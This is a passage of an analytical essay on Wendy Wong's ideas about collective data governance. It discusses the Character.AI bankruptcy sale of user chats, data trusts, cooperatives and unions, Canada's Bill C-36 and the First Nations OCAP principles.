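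TTAM, a non-profit led by 23andMe's co-founder Anne Wojcicki, completed its purchase of nearly all of 23andMe, including the telehealth service, in July 2025. It paid $305 million, or about $20 per customer. TTAM promised to honour the existing privacy policies and to transfer genetic data only to an owner with equivalent protections. Paying customers a dividend would not have secured either promise.

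Character.AI, which lets users talk to chatbots that play characters, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. Its records include conversations in which users treated the chatbots as friends, therapists or romantic partners. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, reports that 42 attorneys general moved to block the sale, saying the data included chats from more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them belonging to minors. In December the company announced the winning bid for its platform and models in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The bid was worth over $32 million, or about $1.50 for each of those accounts, though the company's legal troubles probably lowered the price.

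字母榜, a Chinese technology outlet, reports in *一度与GPT齐名的公司，差点把2100万个账户的隐私偷偷卖了* (2026) that user data would pass to the buyer, though the company said the accounts and data of under-18s would not. In early December the sale still needed the bankruptcy court's approval.

The case shows the weakness of consent that Cofone describes. Character.AI argued that its privacy policy already allowed the transfer, as anoni.net's *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026) explains. On that argument, users had agreed to the sale when they signed up, before they had written to a chatbot and before anyone knew who the buyer would be. A rule requiring consent and payment could have produced the same result, except that each user would have received a dollar or two. The attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia asked for a privacy ombudsman to advise the court,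 but in October the judge only encouraged the company to consider one.

Applying Wong's four values to the sale would suggest asking what the buyer may do with the conversations, although this is not her own comment on the sale. The states wanted to settle that question in advance, so they set nine conditions for handling user data. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, found that the company's standard sale contract included none of them. Under Cofone's proposed limit on purpose, a buyer could use the conversations only for the purpose for which users originally shared them, even if the contract did not say so.

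## Collective control through rights, trusts and cooperatives

When Character.AI's user data came up for sale, state attorneys general asked for conditions on behalf of people who had no organisation of their own. Wong wants people to have a say much earlier, as data stakeholders, when a company or government decides what to record. In *Does privacy exist anymore?*, an interview with The Creative Process, she said people are stakeholders because nobody can create the data without them.

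That reason does not cover everyone Wong wants to protect. Samantha Johnson supplied none of the criminal records that appeared under her name, so by this reasoning she would have no stake in them. Wong's appeal to human rights covers Johnson because it depends on how data affect people, regardless of what they contributed.

### What stakeholders could claim

Wong takes her four values of autonomy, dignity, equality and community from the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights, whose drafters called autonomy "liberty" and community "brotherhood". She told the Schwartz Reisman Institute that she starts from these values because AI may change how data affect any particular right. In her summary of the book, she connects the values with the stickiness of data. Sticky data reduce autonomy by making it harder for people to decide things independently. Because data are permanent and can be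 linked, people cannot tell how others will use their records, which threatens their dignity. Data collectors also have far more power than the people the data come from, which undermines equality, and datafication changes the ties that hold communities together. Wong puts less emphasis on privacy because people who think they have nothing to hide tend to answer "So what?"

One practical demand is data minimisation, the rule that companies should collect only the data they need. Wong told The Creative Process that excessive collection violates autonomy and dignity, and that a company cannot repair the damage by keeping the data private afterwards. She would probably exempt climate science, where more data make better models. That exception does little to weaken her argument, since her example is soil from an Ontario lake. Medical research is a harder case because it also benefits from more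 data, but its data describe people. The rule also depends on who defines the need, since a company that says it aims to predict what customers will buy can claim to need almost any data.

Wong also demands a right to data literacy, as part of the existing right to education. She wants people to understand why a device records what it does and how many choices people make before a system produces an answer, though she does not expect everyone to become a data scientist. She praises Estonia's school programmes, but because curricula change slowly, she wants governments to fund public libraries to teach adults in the meantime.

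Understanding how Ring cameras work does not stop a pedestrian from being filmed. Data literacy is more useful for organising, because people cannot oversee a body that manages their data if they do not know what data do. A library course can explain that algorithms sort people into groups, but only the company can tell someone which groups she is in, so disclosure rules would be needed as well.

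### Companies that govern

International human rights law places its duties on states. Companies are supposed to respect human rights, but Wong asks what happens if they do not. She proposes treating the largest technology companies as governors because they set and enforce rules for billions of people. In *Big Tech*, an essay for the website E-International Relations, she argues that these companies' devices and services are so widespread that the companies also govern life beyond their own platforms.

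She later developed this idea in a November 2025 lecture, which UBC (2025) summarises. She distinguished authority, which people accept as rightful, from power, which gets them to do what they otherwise would not. Political scientists usually think that bodies other than states govern through authority. Wong argued that large technology companies rely on power, because they are so embedded in modern society, and that "monopoly" is too narrow a word for their influence. The title of a column she published in The Globe and Mail in January 2026 called for holding these companies accountable "for governing our lives".

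This is a good reason to give companies duties, but a court would still be needed to enforce them. The United Nations' principles on business and human rights, adopted in 2011, are not binding, so in practice a legislature has to turn them into law. Wong and colleagues doubt that governments will do enough, because they expect the companies' market advantage to carry over into politics. Wong therefore relies on states to act, though she has good reasons to think they will not. Meta's Oversight Board, which uses human rights to judge decisions about posts, is a poor substitute because Meta created it and its cases do not concern what Meta records about users.

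### Trusts, cooperatives and unions

Data intermediaries, organisations that act for groups of people, might fill part of the gap. Duncan and Wong called on Canada to recognise them in law in *Data rights will not save democracy*, a Globe and Mail column of October 2022. They pointed out that a shop can charge a type of customer more without knowing who the individual customers are. A law that protects only identifiable individuals therefore encourages companies to shift harmful practices onto groups. An intermediary could explain terms of service to its members, bargain for them collectively and check that companies keep their promises.

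Jamie Duncan, Wong's co-author, then surveyed such bodies on his own. Duncan (2023), in *Data protection beyond data rights*, warns that the categories overlap, but the main differences are these:

| Body | Who decides | Duty owed | What people pool | Are they paid? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data trust | Trustees | In the strict form, a fiduciary duty, meaning a legal duty of loyalty to the beneficiaries | Data, or rights over data | Only if the trust's terms provide for it |
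| Data cooperative | Members, often with one vote each, and the managers they elect | Managers answer to members under the cooperative's rules | Data | Sometimes; some cooperatives provide useful information or support research instead |
| Data union | Members, through representatives | Representatives answer to members | Bargaining power, including the threat to withhold data | Only if the union wins payment |

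He also covers decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), online groups whose members vote through software that runs on a blockchain. Swash, a browser plug-in that uses this model, sells data and returns profits to its users.

The word "trust" is used especially loosely. The Johns Hopkins Medicine Data Trust governs how a network of American hospitals shares information, which is very different from patients appointing someone to act for them. Sylvie Delacroix and Neil Lawrence, whose 2019 proposal Duncan describes, complained that some projects use the name to appear trustworthy. They want many competing trusts, so that people can choose a trustee to exercise their data rights for them.

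Delacroix and Lawrence's proposal matters for Wong's argument because a trust traditionally needs property. Under English law, a trustee must hold something for the beneficiaries, such as land, shares or a debt. Delacroix and Lawrence would give the trustee people's rights over data, such as access and deletion, so nobody would first have to settle who owns it. Pedestrians could ask one trustee to demand that Ring delete all footage of them, whether or not they owned it.

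Inalienable rights are hard to hand to someone else. According to Duncan, European law did not allow people to delegate their data rights. California does allow it, through authorised agents, and Andrew Yang's project relied on them. An agent normally owes loyalty to the person it acts for and need not own anything, so agency could provide much of what a data trust is meant to provide without property in data. But people can usually dismiss an agent at any time, which protects them from a bad one but also makes the agent's threats less convincing to a company that expects the agent's members to leave.

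A trustee would also have to act for beneficiaries who often disagree. One patient may want researchers to use her records while another wants hers deleted. Trustees who fear a lawsuit from either side may make timid decisions, as Duncan notes of financial trusts.

### Bargaining like maple syrup producers

Duncan and Wong compare collective bargaining over data to the way maple syrup producers get a higher price by negotiating as a group. The comparison is in tension with Wong's complaint, a year later, that talk of data rights treats data as a commodity, because syrup is a commodity that its producers own.

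The two positions are compatible if a group bargains over more than price. Trade unions negotiate safety and hours as well as pay, and the column calls for people to have influence over whether companies collect data at all and what happens to it afterwards. Wong therefore supports data intermediaries, and she objects to individual ownership more than to bargaining. She has not said how much selling she would accept, though the column lists DAOs that negotiate payment for data among its examples and does not criticise them. Duncan, writing alone, is more comfortable with payment and thinks people can claim compensation while also objecting morally to how a company uses data.

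The comparison also leaves out the producers' main source of strength, which is the law. Quebec makes most of the world's maple syrup, and its law sets quotas and requires bulk sales to go through the producers' organisation, so a large buyer can't simply switch to a cheaper farm. A voluntary data union has no similar legal protection against buyers going elsewhere.

Suppose we apply the simple model of Ann and Ben to a very large number of people. A platform wants to predict a trait of each person, and any two people's traits have a correlation of 0.9. If everyone joined a union and withdrew their data, the platform would lose information worth about 0.91 per person. If only half of them did, the platform would lose less than 0.01 per member, because the other half's data would still reveal almost everything the members had in common with them. Each member would then have roughly a hundredth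 of the bargaining power they would have if everyone joined.

Small groups with unusual data have better prospects. Driver's Seat, a cooperative that the column cites, gathered data from people who drive for platforms such as Uber and helped them decide when and where to work. Its members benefited even if most drivers did not join, and it did not have to make Uber pay. Duncan described it as a working cooperative in 2023, though it is unclear whether it still operates.

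The column's other example is the "civic data trust" that Sidewalk Labs, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, proposed to manage data from sensors in a new district of Toronto. Sidewalk Labs abandoned the whole project in 2020, before the trust was set up. The proposal also raised the danger of capture, in which an organisation comes to serve the companies it is supposed to check, because the company that wanted to collect the data had designed the body that would control access to them.

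Unions had achieved the least by the time of Duncan's survey. The Dutch Datavakbond hoped to bargain with Facebook and Google, but it was still lobbying and teaching members to protect their privacy. Even if a union succeeds, the company may leave. Duncan recounts how delivery workers in Canada won the right to unionise in 2020, and their platform, Foodora, then left the country. It paid about $3.5 million to the people who lost work. Meta reacted similarly when Canada passed a law in 2023 to make platforms bargain with news publishers. It blocked news on Facebook and Instagram in Canada, while Google agreed to pay C$100 million a year.

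Cooperatives must also cover their costs. Eva, a ride-hailing cooperative in Montreal, competes with companies that pay workers less and use customers' data more freely. DAOs ask members to vote repeatedly, and Duncan doubts that many people outside a few enthusiastic communities will keep doing so.

### What the law allows

Duncan and Wong wrote their column about Bill C-27, which would have given Canadians rights to see, correct, erase and transfer data about them. They welcomed those rights but objected that the bill did not recognise intermediaries. Both C-27 and a 2020 bill died before Parliament passed them, according to *The Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act (Bill C-36)*, a legal overview.

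The government introduced a third attempt, Bill C-36, on 15 June 2026. CIPPIC's *Bill C-36* (2026), an analysis by a Canadian internet law clinic, describes another law built mainly on individual rights and lists no role for intermediaries. Wong would welcome some of the bill. It covers information that a company infers about a person as well as information the person provides. It also lets companies use data without consent where they have a "legitimate interest", but not to influence someone's behaviour or decisions, a restriction close to her worry about companies steering people. She would find less to support in its treatment of de-identified data, which companies could use for internal research and development. Individuals could sue only after a regulator or court had acted.

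A right to move data could help cooperatives if members could have companies send their records directly to the cooperative. The law firm Fasken (2026) notes that the bill leaves the details of data mobility to later regulations, so the benefit to cooperatives depends largely on whether those regulations let them receive the data.

C-36 also drops the AI rules that were in C-27, according to WeirFoulds, another law firm. Wong may mind this less than most critics of AI companies. At a January 2025 panel, she said that policymakers should focus on data rather than algorithms (University of Toronto, *Experts discuss AI, data and human rights at U of T event*, 2025). In a later lecture, summarised by the Munk School (2025), a school of global affairs in Toronto, she argued that AI regulation must deal with the presence of data throughout human life. A bill about data therefore fits her approach,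 although C-36 still mostly protects people as individuals.

In summer 2026, Parliament of Canada's *C-36, 45th Parliament, 1st session* (2026) recorded the bill at second reading, with no debate yet. In September, Rijo (2026) reported in *Canada's Bill C-36 sets $10 million privacy fines as Parliament returns* that the autumn session would determine the bill's outcome.

The European Union's Data Governance Act, which began to apply in September 2023, regulates commercial data intermediaries and non-profit organisations that collect data people donate for the public good. Duncan explains that intermediaries may negotiate terms for a group and must act in the best interests of the people whose data they handle. In November 2025, however, the European Commission proposed repealing the Act and moving a lighter, voluntary scheme for intermediaries into another law. The proposal suggests that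 legal recognition had not produced intermediaries strong enough for the Commission to keep the existing rules.

### The First Nations exception

Wong and colleagues examine one public, one private and one collective attempt to govern data. They conclude that private solutions do not work, public ones will probably fall short, and some form of collective governance is necessary.

Their public example is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives each person rights such as access and deletion. Duncan notes that groups can use it mainly to seek redress after harm has occurred. The private example is Apple's "privacy nutrition labels", which show what data an app collects. Developers fill in the labels themselves, and users who object can only choose another app. Neither lets a service's users decide together what it may record.

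The example of collective control is the First Nations Information Governance Centre (FNIGC) in Canada, which promotes four principles called OCAP, for ownership, control, access and possession. The principles originated in 1998 with a committee that ran a health survey. As FNIGC's *The First Nations Principles of OCAP®* defines them, ownership means that a community owns its information collectively, just as an individual owns personal information. Control covers every stage of research and information management that affects the community. Access means that First Nations can obtain data about themselves wherever it is held, and can decide who else may see it. Possession is physical control of the data, which lets a community enforce its ownership.

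Following these principles, some First Nations have passed privacy laws, and others have set up committees to review research or signed agreements on sharing data. The federal government's handling of their data gave them good reason to act. FNIGC's *Exploration of the Impact of Canada's Information Management Regime on First Nations* (2022) says that federal officials need a subpoena to see other Canadians' health records, but see First Nations people's medical records daily when approving certain health benefits. The government has also sold access to First Nations data and distributed anonymised data without considering the effect on communities. Statistics drawn from such data can damage a whole community's reputation, and an individual right to privacy does little to prevent this.

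FNIGC's account of ownership is a problem for Wong because it assumes that individuals own their personal information and extends that idea to groups. Co-creation can't explain this account either, because federal officials helped to make many of these records, yet FNIGC does not grant them a share of ownership. It suggests that the government should act as a steward of First Nations data instead of presuming to own the data.

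But FNIGC calls OCAP an expression of jurisdiction and likens it to stewardship over land, so "ownership" here has little to do with a market. A country with jurisdiction over a city can make rules for its houses without owning them or being able to sell them. The principles let a community exclude others and set terms, and leave each First Nation to decide how to share its data. Wong's objection to individual, saleable property does not apply to this kind of ownership. She presumably sees no conflict, since her article with Duncan and Lake treats the Centre as an example of collective governance.

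The case is also hard to copy. First Nations base their claims on self-government, treaties and the Canadian constitution, and people who happen to use the same app would have much less to build on. FNIGC describes itself as a technical body that holds no rights and does not speak for First Nations. Even with governments behind it, progress has been slow. In 2020 FNIGC gave the federal government its *First Nations Data Governance Strategy*, which sets out a plan for a network of regional data centres. FNIGC says a fully working network is still in the future.

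### People outside the group

Salomé Viljoen's *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* rejects both property in data and reforms that rely on each person's dignity, because both leave individuals to make claims on their own. This counts against part of Wong's case, though her values of equality and community partly answer the objection. Viljoen argues that datafication can be wrong because it makes social relations more unequal, even when it does not reduce anyone's autonomy. She would treat many kinds of data as a collective resource and have democratic institutions weigh the interests of everyone affected, including people the data do not describe.

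An intermediary answers only to its members. Suppose the owners of Ring doorbells on one street formed a cooperative and voted to sell their footage. The vote would be democratic, but the pedestrians in the footage would have no say. Duncan describes a possible remedy, Sean McDonald's "civic trust", whose trustees would serve a public purpose instead of a fixed list of beneficiaries and would involve the public in decisions. Somebody would still have to choose the trustees, and Ring would have more time and money than the pedestrians to spend on influencing that choice.

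A city council could also set the rules for doorbell cameras, since many of the pedestrians they record can vote in its elections. Companies would lobby the council, as Wong and colleagues expect them to do at every level of politics. But its rules could apply to every doorbell camera on the street, including those whose owners had never joined a trust or cooperative.
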